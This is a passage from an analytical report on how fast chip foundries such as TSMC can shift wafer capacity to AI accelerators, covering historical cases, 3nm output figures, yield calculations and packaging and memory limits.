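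The shortage of car chips began with a fall in demand. Car sales had been weak since 2018, and the pandemic depressed them further in 2020. TSMC's automotive customers kept reducing their orders through the third quarter, when TSMC's automotive revenue fell by 23%. Demand recovered suddenly in the fourth quarter, but by then other customers had filled many of the production lines.

In January 2021 Wei said most of the shortage was at old nodes, especially 40nm, 55nm and 0.13 micron. Many of the missing chips were microcontrollers, simple computers on a single chip that control parts such as brakes and windows. A modern car needs dozens of them, and a carmaker can't finish a car if one is missing.

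Carmakers and governments asked for help, Taiwan News reported, and in January 2021 TSMC said it would give priority to car chips. The governments included those of Germany, Japan and the United States. Taiwan's economics ministry said TSMC had agreed to set aside extra capacity, according to TechPowerUp. The governments appear to have used persuasion rather than compulsory powers.

To make more car chips, TSMC adjusted delivery schedules with its other customers and moved some older designs to newer nodes that had more room. It also ran car chips as priority batches, called hot lots or "super hot runs", according to the trade site SemiMedia. In May it told the Taipei Times (2021) that it had taken capacity from customers in other industries, even though they also faced high demand. It said this a day after the US Commerce Department finished a second round of meetings about the shortage.

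TSMC reported that it increased microcontroller output by 60% from 2020 to 2021. It did so "with a fixed short-term capacity", according to a company statement quoted by Reuters (2021). But output had fallen in 2020, and the 2021 level was only 30% above that of 2019, so nearly two-fifths of the increase restored lost production. TSMC's total wafer shipments grew by 15% in 2021, based on its annual figures, so microcontrollers still gained much more than they would have from general growth.

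The 60% figure was a forecast when TSMC announced it. Output in the first half of 2021 was 30% higher than a year earlier, according to Supply Chain Dive (2021). If 2020 production was even across the year, second-half output had to be 90% higher than a year earlier to reach 60% for the full year. Taiwan News reported that TSMC repeated the 60% claim around a White House meeting in September, when a quarter of the year remained. The claim is plausible, but it comes from TSMC, which was under political pressure to show progress.

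In April Wei expected the car chip shortage to ease in the third quarter, and in July he expected it to be greatly reduced from that quarter on. The first substantial relief for carmakers was therefore expected at least six months after TSMC made car chips its priority. This is close to the five to seven months estimated for accelerators under starting point (a), but the comparison is loose because older chips have fewer layers but pass through more companies on the way to the finished product.

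Even that forecast was too optimistic for many carmakers. In August Toyota said it would cut its planned global production for September by 40%, partly because COVID-19 outbreaks had disrupted suppliers in South-East Asia, where many of the world's chips are packaged and tested. Cold weather in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip plant had reduced supply earlier in the year. These events make it impossible to say how much of the delay came from TSMC's own production.

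The amount of capacity involved was small. Automotive chips provided about 3% of TSMC's revenue in 2020, so even if all of them had been microcontrollers, a 60% increase would have been worth less than 2% of revenue. The share of wafers was probably larger, because wafers on old nodes are relatively cheap, but it was still small.

### What carries over to accelerators

The most transferable finding is that a foundry can quickly stop starting wafers for a customer. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's production starts on the day the United States announced the new rules, even though Huawei was a major customer and the rules were not yet final. This supports the view that a government order would add days or weeks to a diversion, rather than quarters. However, the United States had strong leverage over TSMC, which depends on American equipment and software. A government with less leverage might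 get a slower response.

Refilling the line with accelerators would be harder than refilling it with phone chips. The customers that replaced Huawei mostly wanted the same kinds of chips, so the mix of work on the machines changed little. Few of those chips needed HBM or CoWoS, so the Huawei case doesn't show how fast those supplies could grow.

The car chip reallocation is better evidence of what political pressure can do. Pressure from governments that together controlled much of TSMC's market was enough to make it prioritise automotive customers, which provided a few percent of its revenue, over customers in faster-growing industries. But TSMC could do this without seriously harming any major customer. Diverting most of Apple's 3nm wafers would be a much bigger demand on the company.

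The car-chip case also involved old nodes, whose tools and products are very different from those at the leading edge. Its six-month delay should therefore get little weight compared with the engineering estimates for 3nm.

Both cases took place during the same pandemic boom, and there is no similar foundry to compare with TSMC that went through the boom without losing a customer or facing political pressure. If Huawei had stayed, TSMC's revenue might have grown even faster. The public record can't rule this out, because TSMC publishes neither its utilisation nor its allocation of wafers by customer. TSMC also had reasons to present both events favourably, to investors in 2020 and to governments in 2021. Its revenue figures are more reliable than its descriptions of how full the fabs were, but less informative about reallocation.

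No government has yet both forbidden a foundry to serve one large customer and told it which product to make instead. The Huawei case suggests that a government with enough influence can easily cut off a customer. Directing what a foundry makes also seems possible on a small scale, judging by the car-chip case, but the extra wafers may do little good for months if another part of the supply chain has a shortage.

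## Observed shifts toward AI chips in 2025 and 2026

Foundries reallocated capacity in 2025 and 2026 because customers wanted more AI chips and expensive memory depressed phone sales, not because any government ordered it. News reports often describe this as AI pushing phones out of the fabs, which combines four changes that take very different amounts of time.

| Change | What happens | Wait before the first accelerator wafer starts |
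|---|---|---|
| Reassigned wafer starts | A line that was making consumer chips starts accelerator wafers instead | Almost none, if the masks exist |
| Line conversion | The foundry refits tools from one node to another, such as 5nm to 3nm | 6–12 months, as reported |
| New tools | The foundry installs extra machines | Months in an existing building (assumed); two to three years in a new fab |
| Customer moves to another node | A phone company designs its next processor for 2nm and leaves its 3nm wafers to others | At least two to three years of planning |

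The planning time comes from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), on which Wei described how early the company now starts working with its customers. Of these changes, only reassigned wafer starts count as diversion in the strict sense. A phone company that moves to another node also frees its old line for accelerators, but nobody has to take wafers away from it.

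### How much 3nm output has grown

TSMC doesn't publish its capacity by node, so the monthly figures come from suppliers and the press. The most complete set is in *TSMC, AI 수요에 첨단 반도체 증산⋯美·日 생산도 확대* (정, 2026), a Korean article that cites Taiwan's United Daily News (UDN). TechNode relayed a figure for the second quarter from the Chinese trade site Icsmart. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report on chip exports by the think tank IFP, gives a wider range for the end of the year.

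| Period | 3nm wafers a month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 120,000–130,000 | 정 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 160,000–175,000 | TechNode |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 180,000 | 정 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 140,000–200,000 | IFP |
| Mid-2027 (forecast) | 210,000 | 정 |

Forecasts of this kind have been too high before. In June 2024, TechNode's *Apple, Qualcomm, Nvidia, AMD fully book TSMC's 3nm capacity until 2026* (2024) cited industry sources who expected output to reach 120,000 to 180,000 wafers a month. Eighteen months later, output was still near the bottom of that range.

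TSMC's revenue provides a rough check. The table below shows total revenue multiplied by the shares TSMC reported for each node and product type. *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) gives the node shares for the third quarter. As with the 2020 estimates, the node figures are approximate.

| Quarter | Total, $ billion | 3nm | 5nm | Smartphone chips | High-performance computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
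| Q4 2025 | 33.7 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 18.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 35.9 | 9.0 | 12.9 | 9.3 | 21.9 |
| Q2 2026 | 40.2 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 8.8 | 26.5 |
| Q3 2026 | 46.7 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 9.8 | 31.8 |

Revenue from 3nm grew by about 63% in three quarters, so a large rise in output is believable. Higher prices probably explain some of the growth, since TechNode also reported that TSMC planned to charge up to 15% more for 3nm wafers in the second half of the year.

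### Where the extra 3nm wafers came from

TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches the planned level, but it made an exception for 3nm because of AI demand. The first of the additional fabs, in Tainan, should start volume production only in the first half of 2027, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026). No new 3nm fab opened in 2026, so the 50,000 to 60,000 extra wafers a month expected by the end of that year have to come from existing buildings.

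TSMC can increase its leading-edge output by fitting more machines into its existing fabs, refitting 5nm tools, or raising the output of each tool. In July 2026 it raised its investment budget for the year to $60–64 billion, with 70–80% of that for advanced processes. Much of the money probably goes to 2nm, which was growing faster. TSMC is also closing two old fabs that process smaller wafers and plans to use the space to support leading-edge work.

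Older lines can also help without a full conversion. Wei has repeatedly mentioned "flexible capacity support" among the 7nm, 5nm and 3nm nodes, without explaining how it works. He most likely means that TSMC sends some 3nm wafers to an older fab for certain layers, such as upper wiring that doesn't need EUV, and then brings them back. The 7nm lines would be good candidates. Their quarterly revenue stayed between about $4.4 billion and $4.7 billion while the company's total revenue grew by 39%, so they may have had spare machine time. Sharing layers would help most when 3nm production is limited by tools that the older fabs also have, and it would not ease a shortage of EUV machines.

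Line conversion probably supplied well under half of the extra wafers. If TSMC had refitted a large part of its 5nm lines, 5nm revenue should have fallen, but it rose 11% between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Higher prices or better productivity could have offset the loss of some capacity, but probably not tens of thousands of wafers a month.

Reassigning a wafer start changes the product but not the total output, so diversion at 3nm appears in how customers divide the total, not in its growth. Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis expect AI chips to take just under 60% of 3nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with the 2027 figure reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. If the node averages 155,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027, roughly as the reported path implies, AI chips would gain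 79,000 wafers a month. Growth of the node would supply 45,000 of them, and the other 34,000, a little over two-fifths, would come from phones, PCs and other products.

### How phone chips leave 3nm

Much of that transfer happens because phone companies move to a newer node. In January 2026, TechNode's *TSMC slows launch of new 3nm projects, encourages clients to consider 2nm* (2026) relayed a Chinese report that AI chips and flagship phone processors had filled the 3nm lines, so TSMC was steering customers still in early planning towards 2nm. *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* (Liu, 2026) reports that by July, phone-chip companies were moving their flagship processors to 2nm, mainly to secure more supply.

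The 2nm node soon became crowded as well. 정 gives its capacity as 90,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 and 110,000 by mid-2027, while TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) gives a figure in between. In September, Liu expected phone-chip companies to keep dividing their products between nodes through 2027 (*2nm capacity crunch may keep smartphone SoC makers on split-node strategy*, 2026). Some 3nm phone wafers would therefore remain available to divert for at least another year.

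A phone company can easily give up capacity on its current node by moving to a newer one, since it designs a new flagship processor every year anyway. A government could not speed this up much, because the processors that moved off 3nm in 2026 had been in development long before anyone knew how scarce 3nm capacity would become.

Reports conflict on whether TSMC gave AI customers priority. In April, Wei told investors that the company did not "play favorites". Wccftech's *TSMC’s 3nm Chip Capacity Has Become So Constrained* relayed a DIGITIMES report that only "loyal" customers were getting 3nm chips, which fits CNAS's account of TSMC favouring steady buyers. In September, supply-chain sources told DIGITIMES that Apple and Nvidia still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). They also said that Annapurna, Amazon's chip unit, had gained 3nm capacity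 after taping out more AI chips. None of these reports describes an AI company taking wafers that TSMC had promised to Apple.

However, Apple's Mac supply was limited in the spring of 2026, and Liu, in *TSMC’s 3nm crunch will keep Apple Mac supply constrained*, attributed this to the shortage of advanced chips. This is the clearest sign of a consumer product losing out on 3nm capacity. But Apple may only have failed to get extra wafers when Mac demand was strong, which is a much milder setback than losing wafers it had already ordered.

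TSMC's sales by product also suggest that phones supplied only a small part of the capacity for AI. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, smartphone revenue fell by about $2 billion and high-performance computing revenue rose by about $8 billion. Even if AI chips replaced every dollar of lost phone revenue, that would account for only a quarter of the increase. The true share is probably lower, because phone-chip sales usually dip after the new iPhone season. Wei noted in April that expensive phones were selling better than cheap ones. Cheap phones mostly use processors from older nodes, so weak phone sales freed more capacity at 4nm than at 3nm.

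### Phone order cuts at 4nm

In spring 2026, several websites reported that Qualcomm and MediaTek had cut 4nm production by 20,000 to 30,000 wafers, or 15 million to 20 million chips. Memory costs led to the cuts by leaving phone makers little to spend on processors. DRAM, a phone's working memory, had reached 35% of the component cost of an entry-level phone, and flash storage another 19%, according to Saleem's *TSMC Reportedly Converting Its 4nm Node Capacity Into 3nm Chip Production Lines*.

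Saleem's *MediaTek, Qualcomm Reportedly Slash Shipments Of 4nm Mobile Chips*, the earliest article in the chain of reports behind that number, cites only "recent reports". The later articles repeat the same figures, so they add no independent evidence.

The earlier reports also omit the period over which the cut applies. Index.vn's *RAM prices surge nearly fourfold as TSMC abandons 4nm chip line* adds one, giving the cut as 20,000 to 30,000 wafers per month. The wafer and chip counts are consistent with each other, since they imply about 670 to 750 chips per wafer, which is reasonable for a small phone processor. But a monthly cut would remove 180 million to 240 million chips a year, probably too many for two companies at one node when the world buys roughly 1.2 billion phones a year. A one-time cut is more plausible, and spread over a year it would free only about 1,700 to 2,500 wafers a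 month.

### Who used the freed 4nm capacity

News reports most often name AMD as the customer for the freed capacity. KOCPC's *Will the cold winter in the mobile phone industry turn into nutrients* (2026) claims that AMD took over the freed 4nm and 5nm capacity to make server processors. Its evidence is a remark by AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, that the company was shipping far more processors than before, including its Turin and Genoa server chips. The quoted remark doesn't mention Qualcomm, MediaTek or any freed capacity. Digital Citizen's *AMD gains extra TSMC capacity as smartphone chip demand slows* repeats the story more cautiously.

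The timing also weakens the claim. Su was describing AMD's first quarter, from January to March 2026. Chips shipped in that quarter came from wafers that TSMC started in late 2025 or earlier, because a wafer spends three to four months in the fab and packaging takes more time. The phone cuts became news only in spring 2026. AMD's first-quarter growth could therefore have come from these cuts only if they began months before anyone reported them.

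AMD may still have taken some of the wafers later in the year. It was already making both server processors in volume in the 5nm family, so it could have used the freed slots at once, as in starting point (a). Server processors also serve AI demand, though they are not accelerators. In July, Wei said AI agents were increasing the need for ordinary processors in AI data centres.

The 4nm lines may not have stood idle. Saleem described them as increasingly idle in spring 2026, but Brown (2026) wrote in May, in *TSMC Supply Tighter than Demand at the Leading Edge*, that 3nm and 4nm were both fully loaded. TSMC's 5nm revenue, which includes 4nm, rose slightly between the first and second quarters. Either the cuts were small or other customers quickly took the freed capacity. Nvidia, whose Blackwell accelerators use a 4nm process, is at least as likely as AMD to have done so.

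### Converting 4nm lines to 3nm

By early April 2026, English-language sites were also reporting that TSMC had begun converting some 4nm lines to 3nm. OnMSFT attributes this to UDN, the newspaper behind the monthly output figures. TSMC has confirmed the broader programme of refitting 5nm tools for 3nm, but not how long a conversion takes. The estimate that it takes 6 to 12 months therefore has only one known source.

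Saleem's estimate that 3nm lines can reuse 80–90% of the 4nm equipment is plausible. IFP gives 85–90% and attributes the figure to TSMC. The foundry still has to obtain and install the remaining tools, adjust the process and requalify the line. The schedule could easily depend on when a few scarce machines, such as EUV scanners, are delivered.

If a conversion began in April 2026, the first 3nm wafers could start between October 2026 and April 2027. The accelerators would reach servers five to seven months later, or 11 to 19 months after the conversion began. Moving an accelerator to another line with full testing takes about as long. A conversion also reduces output during the work, because tools can't process wafers while engineers refit them. Anyone who needs accelerators within a year would do better to make an older accelerator on the unconverted 4nm line.

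TSMC had started on the conversions before the fall in phone demand that several reports present as the reason for them. The 2024 TechNode article described a plan to convert 5nm equipment to 3nm, at a time when Apple's coming iPhones were a major source of demand for the node. In January 2026, before the reports of phone cuts, Wei said TSMC would convert 5nm capacity "wherever necessary". Weak phone sales may have let TSMC convert more lines or convert them sooner.

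### Nvidia's H20 and the nine-month restart

Nvidia has twice had to decide what to do with capacity for accelerators it could not sell in China. The first case involved the H20, a chip it designed to comply with American export rules. In April 2025 the United States began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia gave up the capacity it had booked. In July the government said it would grant licences. The Information then reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told journalists in Beijing that TSMC had already moved the H20 lines to other customers' chips. He said making new H20s from scratch could take nine months.

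This is the most direct public statement about restarting an accelerator after its production slots went to something else. The design was finished and TSMC had made the chip only months before, so the five to seven months of starting point (a) should apply once wafers start. The remaining two to four months could be the wait for a production slot, HBM and packaging. In a breakout, a government could remove the wait for a slot, but it could not create HBM by decree.

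However, the nine-month estimate came from Nvidia, which still had H20s in stock, and the prospect of a long wait would have encouraged customers to buy them. Later that July, Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s from TSMC. Chinese authorities soon discouraged purchases and Nvidia reportedly told some suppliers to stop work, so the estimate was never properly tested.

### What moved from the H200 to Vera Rubin

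The second case involved the H200, a more powerful chip from the same generation. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to China, and in January Huang said the company had "fired up" its supply chain. By early March Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s, according to IFP. It then paused production while it waited for China to approve the imports, and the reported switch to Vera Rubin came during this pause. In mid-March, after China had given its approval, Huang announced that Nvidia would restart H200 production.

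TSMC can have converted little or no factory equipment, because the two chips use different nodes, refitting the tools would have taken months, and the pause lasted only a few weeks. TSMC could instead have kept the 4nm wafers for other Nvidia products. IFP judges that lines can switch between the H200's process and Blackwell's by changing settings such as temperature and pressure, without replacing the main tools. A Vera Rubin system also contains networking chips, and if some of these use the 5nm family, the freed wafers could have gone to them directly.

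Nvidia could only partly transfer memory and packaging between the H200 and Rubin. The H200 uses HBM3e and Rubin uses the newer HBM4, so Nvidia could not use finished memory stacks made for one in the other. Two of the three suppliers, SK Hynix and Micron, make the memory dies for both types on the same process, but switching between them takes time. Both accelerators need CoWoS packaging, but in different versions that share only some equipment. Most likely, Nvidia changed its future bookings with TSMC and its other suppliers, and news reports described this as if the production lines themselves had moved.

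Blackwell could have benefited much sooner than Rubin because Blackwell's B200 uses the same type of HBM3e stack as the H200. Nvidia could therefore redirect the memory without any change in suppliers' production. An H200 uses six stacks and a B200 uses eight, so IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s could delay 75,000 B200s when memory is the limit.

The H200 case was also small, since 250,000 H200s need only about 6,400 wafers at the 39 working dies per wafer assumed earlier for a large accelerator. Few of those wafers could have been new, because a wafer started after the December announcement would have left the fab in March at the earliest. Nvidia must have had finished dies or partly processed wafers in reserve. That would explain how it could deliver H200s within about three months, although Huang had estimated nine months for the H20. For a party planning a breakout, a reserve of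 finished dies could save more time than any change to the production lines, if the party also had the HBM to go with them.

Nvidia may have made a more direct switch from consumer chips to AI. It reportedly cancelled its new gaming graphics chips for 2026, and IFP adds that it was expected to cut production of some existing ones by 30–40% to save memory for AI chips. Its current gaming chips use the same family of processes as Blackwell, so the spare wafers could be used for Blackwell accelerators with little delay. But Nvidia was responding to a memory shortage, so it may not have had enough HBM to turn all of those wafers into finished accelerators.

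### Intel and Samsung

Intel made a similar shift inside its own fabs. On its October 2025 earnings call, it said it was short of capacity on older processes and would favour server processors over cheap PC chips. In January 2026 its finance chief, David Zinsner, said the company had begun moving wafers towards servers in the third quarter of 2025, but that the resulting wafers would not leave the fab until late in the first quarter of 2026. The delay was roughly six to nine months.

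Intel designs, makes and sells both kinds of processor, so it had no outside customer to compensate and no new design to bring in. Even so, the shift took at least the three to four months that a wafer is estimated to spend in the fab, and probably longer. Intel seems to have changed the mix gradually. Zinsner also made clear that Intel could not abandon the PC market, which gave it a commercial reason to limit the shift. A government would not have that reason.

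Samsung, by contrast, had spare capacity and too few customers. Korean newspapers reported underused foundry lines and heavy losses through much of 2025. As TSMC's 3nm lines filled up, some of its major customers considered moving orders to Samsung and Intel, according to TechInsights' *Utilization in High-Value Nodes Spikes* (2026). Tesla had already placed its large order with Samsung, and KOCPC mentions reports that AMD was negotiating for 2nm capacity there.

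Low yields make Samsung's spare capacity less useful for accelerators than for phones. Korean reports in late 2025 put the yield of its 2nm process at around 50–60%. If defects fall at random, the yield of a die eight times as large is the smaller die's yield raised to the eighth power. A process that yields 90% on phone chips would then yield 43% on an accelerator die of that size, and one that yields 55% on phone chips would yield less than 1%. Actual accelerator yields are higher, because designers include spare circuits and sell dies with some faulty parts switched off. But a line that is good enough for phones may still produce very few large accelerators. Smaller AI chips, or several small dies packaged together, would suit it better.

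### The pace of voluntary change

In nearly all of these cases, the company whose product lost capacity was willing to give it up. Qualcomm and MediaTek were selling fewer cheap phone chips, Nvidia and Intel moved wafers between their own products, and phone companies left 3nm for a better node. TSMC never had to take a large volume of wafers from a customer determined to keep them.

TSMC had strong reasons to divert wafers to AI chips. In November 2025 Wei put demand for 3nm wafers at about three times what TSMC could supply, and some customers were reportedly offering double the normal price, according to IFP. TSMC responded by adding tools, converting capacity and asking customers to consider 2nm. It also began discussing whether it could use Terafab, the chip plant that Elon Musk plans to build, as 张 reported in October 2026. TSMC was clearly not diverting wafers as fast as it physically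 could, since it was looking for space in a customer's unbuilt plant before cutting Apple's orders.

Monthly non-AI wafer production is expected to fall by 34,000 wafers between 2026 and 2027, an average drop of just under 3,000 each month. This is best read as the minimum speed at which capacity can shift. When the United States cut off Huawei, TSMC stopped new wafer starts for the company in a day. Rubin's masks already exist, so a government could order a much larger change at 3nm immediately.

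The supply of finished accelerators might not speed up nearly as much. In 2026, customers had planned their chips years ahead and reserved enough HBM and packaging capacity for them. A sudden order to make accelerators would come without that preparation. If it also came in a year when phones were selling well, every wafer would have to come from a customer that still wanted it.

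## How many extra accelerators diverted wafers yield

If a government ordered a large shift at 3nm, the number of extra accelerators would depend on how many wafers phones still use, how many working dies each wafer gives, and how much packaging and memory is available to finish the dies. A quarter of the 3nm wafers meant for phones in 2026 could supply dies for roughly 0.7 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's Rubin accelerators, but nearly all the packaging and memory those accelerators need already has buyers.

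### Dies per wafer and yield

A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

dies per wafer ≈ πd²/(4A) − πd/√(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies at the edge. For a 300 mm wafer and a phone chip of 100 mm², the result is 707 − 67 = 640 dies. For an accelerator die of 800 mm², it is 88.4 − 23.6, or about 65 dies. The incomplete dies are 9% of the potential total for the phone chip and 27% for the accelerator.

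The simplest yield formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single defect ruins a die:

yield = e^(−A × D)

D is the number of defects per square centimetre, and A is now in square centimetres. At an assumed 0.1 defects per cm², the yield is 90% for the phone chip and 45% for the accelerator die. The table shows how much the yield depends on defect density. Each Rubin accelerator needs two large dies.

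| Defects per cm² (assumed) | Working phone chips per wafer | Working 800 mm² dies per wafer | Two-die accelerators per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 609 | 43 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 579 | 29 | 14 |
| 0.2 | 524 | 13 | 6 |

Doubling the defect density from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number of working phone chips by a tenth and the number of working accelerators by more than half. At a defect density of 0.1, each accelerator uses as much wafer area as about 40 phone chips.

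Real accelerator yields are usually higher than the formula gives, because some faulty dies are still good enough to sell. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research institute's estimates of chip supply, puts yields at advanced nodes at 50–85%, with large dies towards the bottom of that range. At those yields, a wafer with 65 dies produces 16 to 27 two-die accelerators. The 60% yield assumed earlier in valuing an accelerator wafer is within the range. Foundries keep actual yields secret, so 14 accelerators per wafer is best treated as a cautious estimate for a design that tolerates few faults.

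### SemiAnalysis's estimate for phone wafers

Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the most direct estimate of what a diversion would yield. In March 2026 they expected phone chips to use 437,000 wafer starts at 3nm that year. They calculated how many Rubins TSMC could make from part of that total, or how many of Google's TPU v7s it could make instead.

| Share of phone wafers moved | Wafers | Extra Rubins | Or extra TPU v7s |
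|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21,850 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million |
| 25% | 109,250 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million |

The 25% row implies 6.4 Rubins or 13.7 TPUs per wafer. The 5% row is consistent with both figures after rounding. For example, at 6.4 Rubins per wafer, that row would give 0.14 million Rubins.

The two columns count only the accelerators the wafers could supply, before any limit on memory and packaging. They don't measure computing power, since one Rubin can do much more work than one TPU v7.

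### Why the estimate gives so few Rubins per wafer

The geometric estimate averaged about 14.5 Rubins per wafer, more than twice the 6.4 that SemiAnalysis's figures imply. SemiAnalysis sells the underlying models to clients and did not publish the conversion, so the reason for the gap has to be inferred.

Companion chips are probably part of it. An Nvidia rack with 72 Rubins also holds 36 Vera processors, and Chiam and colleagues write that all of Vera's silicon uses the same 3nm variant as Rubin. The NVLink 6 switch, which passes data between Rubins in a rack, is also a 3nm chip. If each Vera and each switch chip takes about one large die, and there is one of each for every two Rubins, a complete system needs three large dies per Rubin instead of two. The 29 working dies on a wafer would then be enough for 9.7 Rubins.

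Switches between racks add little. Each Rubin has 1.6 terabits per second of outside bandwidth, and a current switch chip handles 102.4. Even a network with three layers of switches would need less than a tenth of a switch chip per Rubin. The optical links also use 3nm chips, but these are small.

Companion chips therefore explain about two-fifths of the extra wafer area per Rubin. To explain all of it, they would have to take up more silicon than the Rubin itself. Low yield could explain the rest. With three dies per Rubin, 6.4 Rubins per wafer implies that only 30% of large dies work, which corresponds to about 0.15 defects per cm² if no faulty dies are rescued. A 30% yield is low compared with Epoch's range, though less surprising for a large chip in its first year. Packaging losses can't account for much, since *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reports that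 nearly all CoWoS packages work.

Companion chips explain the difference better than a year-end cutoff does, because TPUs pass data directly to their neighbours and don't need an equivalent of the NVLink switch. SemiAnalysis may also have counted only accelerators finished before the end of 2026, which would exclude those made from wafers moved in the autumn. But that cutoff would reduce the TPU figure by a similar proportion, and 13.7 TPUs per wafer is already close to the geometric result for two large dies. The cutoff could be the main cause only if a TPU v7 uses much less silicon than a Rubin.

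For complete Nvidia racks, 6 to 10 Rubins per wafer is a reasonable range. A party that already had enough processors and switches, or could make them at another node, might get 14 or more per wafer. The 25% diversion would then supply dies for about 1.6 million Rubins instead of 0.7 million.

### How AI's existing share limits the gain

How much an extra 0.7 million accelerators matters depends on how many the foundry already makes. Suppose a node produces N wafers a month, a share s of them already carries AI chips, and the foundry moves a fraction f of the remaining wafers to AI.

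1. Before the diversion, AI chips get sN wafers.
2. Other products get (1 − s)N, of which the foundry moves f(1 − s)N.
3. AI chips now get sN + f(1 − s)N.
4. Dividing by the original sN gives the multiplier on AI wafer output:

multiplier = 1 + f(1 − s)/s

Chiam and colleagues put s at just under 60% for 3nm in 2026 and project 86% for 2027. Their count includes the processors and network chips that go with accelerators. The 5% row describes a hypothetical node where phone and PC chips use almost all the wafers.

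| AI share of the node's wafers (s) | 25% of the rest diverted | 50% diverted | All diverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (hypothetical) | 5.75 | 10.5 | 20 |
| 60% (3nm, 2026) | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| 86% (3nm, 2027, projected) | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

The larger AI's existing share of wafers, the less a diversion can add. If a foundry had switched all its 3nm phone and PC capacity to AI chips in 2026, its AI wafer output would increase by two-thirds. If the 2027 projection is right, the same switch a year later would add only 16%. If AI's share were 5%, the switch would multiply AI wafer output by 20.

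SemiAnalysis's larger scenario diverts a quarter of phone wafers and none from PC or other chips, so its effect is smaller than the 25% column suggests. At the average 3nm output of 155,000 wafers a month assumed earlier for 2026, non-AI products use about 744,000 wafers in the year, 59% of them for phones. Diverting a quarter of the phone wafers therefore moves about 15% of all non-AI wafers and gives a multiplier of 1.10.

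These multipliers describe the rate of production once the diverted wafers start to arrive. With a delay of five to seven months, only about half of the increase would reach servers in the first year. The multipliers also assume that one phone wafer frees capacity for exactly one accelerator wafer, which slightly overstates the gain because accelerators need extra wiring layers.

The answer also depends on which wafers are counted in the total. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12% of the world's 3nm to 5nm logic wafers in 2025, and its other publications give 10% and 11%. At 12%, diverting all the rest to AI accelerators would multiply AI output by 8.3.

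Epoch's share is much lower mainly because it covers an earlier year and includes the 5nm family as well, which is still used for many other products. It also counts only accelerators, not their companion chips. The 60% share is more useful for Rubin, because 5nm lines can't make it. For anyone willing to use Nvidia's older Blackwell, the relevant figure would be AI's share of the 5nm family alone, which neither estimate provides.

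### Output depends on the scarcest part

A multiplier on wafers becomes a multiplier on accelerators only if packaging and HBM grow in step. The number of finished accelerators is the smallest of three quantities:

accelerators = min(W × w, C × c, M ÷ m)

- W is the number of logic wafers and w the accelerators each can supply.
- C is the number of CoWoS wafers and c the working packages on each.
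- M is the amount of HBM and m the amount in one accelerator.

If the supplies of logic wafers, packaging and memory are each enough for the same number of accelerators, more wafers alone would only produce unpackaged dies. If wafers are the scarcest of the three, extra wafers yield more accelerators until packaging or memory runs out.

The scarcest input has changed quickly. Epoch's *Methodology* estimates that the four large designers used 98–99% of CoWoS output around the end of 2024, and 83–86% from the second quarter of 2025, after TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% by the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) calls logic the softer constraint in those years, because AI companies could outbid phone makers for existing wafers. By March 2026 Chiam and colleagues considered wafers the main limit. In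 September Chen reported that 3nm wafers and CoWoS were both in short supply.

If TSMC planned well, wafers and packaging would run short at the same time. According to Chiam and colleagues, TSMC sizes its packaging capacity for the wafers it expects to have, because any more would sit unused.

### Packaging

Unlike a logic wafer, a CoWoS wafer becomes the layer that connects the dies and memory on top of it. TSMC cuts it into large rectangles, one per accelerator. Epoch estimates how many fit on a wafer by adding up the areas of the parts on each rectangle. For Rubin, two dies of 800 mm² and eight HBM stacks of 11 by 11 mm cover about 2,570 mm². The dies-per-wafer formula gives 14 rectangles of that size, but the parts need gaps between them, so 12 is a reasonable assumption. At a 98% yield, 0.7 million Rubins would need about 60,000 CoWoS wafers, or 5,000 a month over a year.

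Estimates of TSMC's CoWoS capacity have risen steeply, and none of those below comes from TSMC itself.

| Source | Forecast | CoWoS wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| DIGITIMES, an earlier forecast | End of 2026 | 88,000 |
| Epoch AI | End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 |
| TrendForce | 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| Chen, July 2026 | 2027 | At least 200,000 |

The third row comes from TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026), which relays investors' estimates reported by a Taiwanese newspaper. The same article includes a forecast that outside packaging companies will add another 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) identifies the 2027 figure as market chatter. If TrendForce's range is right, the DIGITIMES forecast was too low by at least a quarter.

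If TSMC's capacity rose evenly from 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 130,000 at the end of 2026, it would process about 1.2 million wafers in the year. The 25% diversion would need 5% of them, or about 5,000 a month. But demand exceeded supply by about 20% in June 2026, and investors expected the gap to narrow only to 10% by the end of the year. At that point a 10% gap would be 13,000 wafers a month, so existing customers could use more than twice the capacity the diversion would need.

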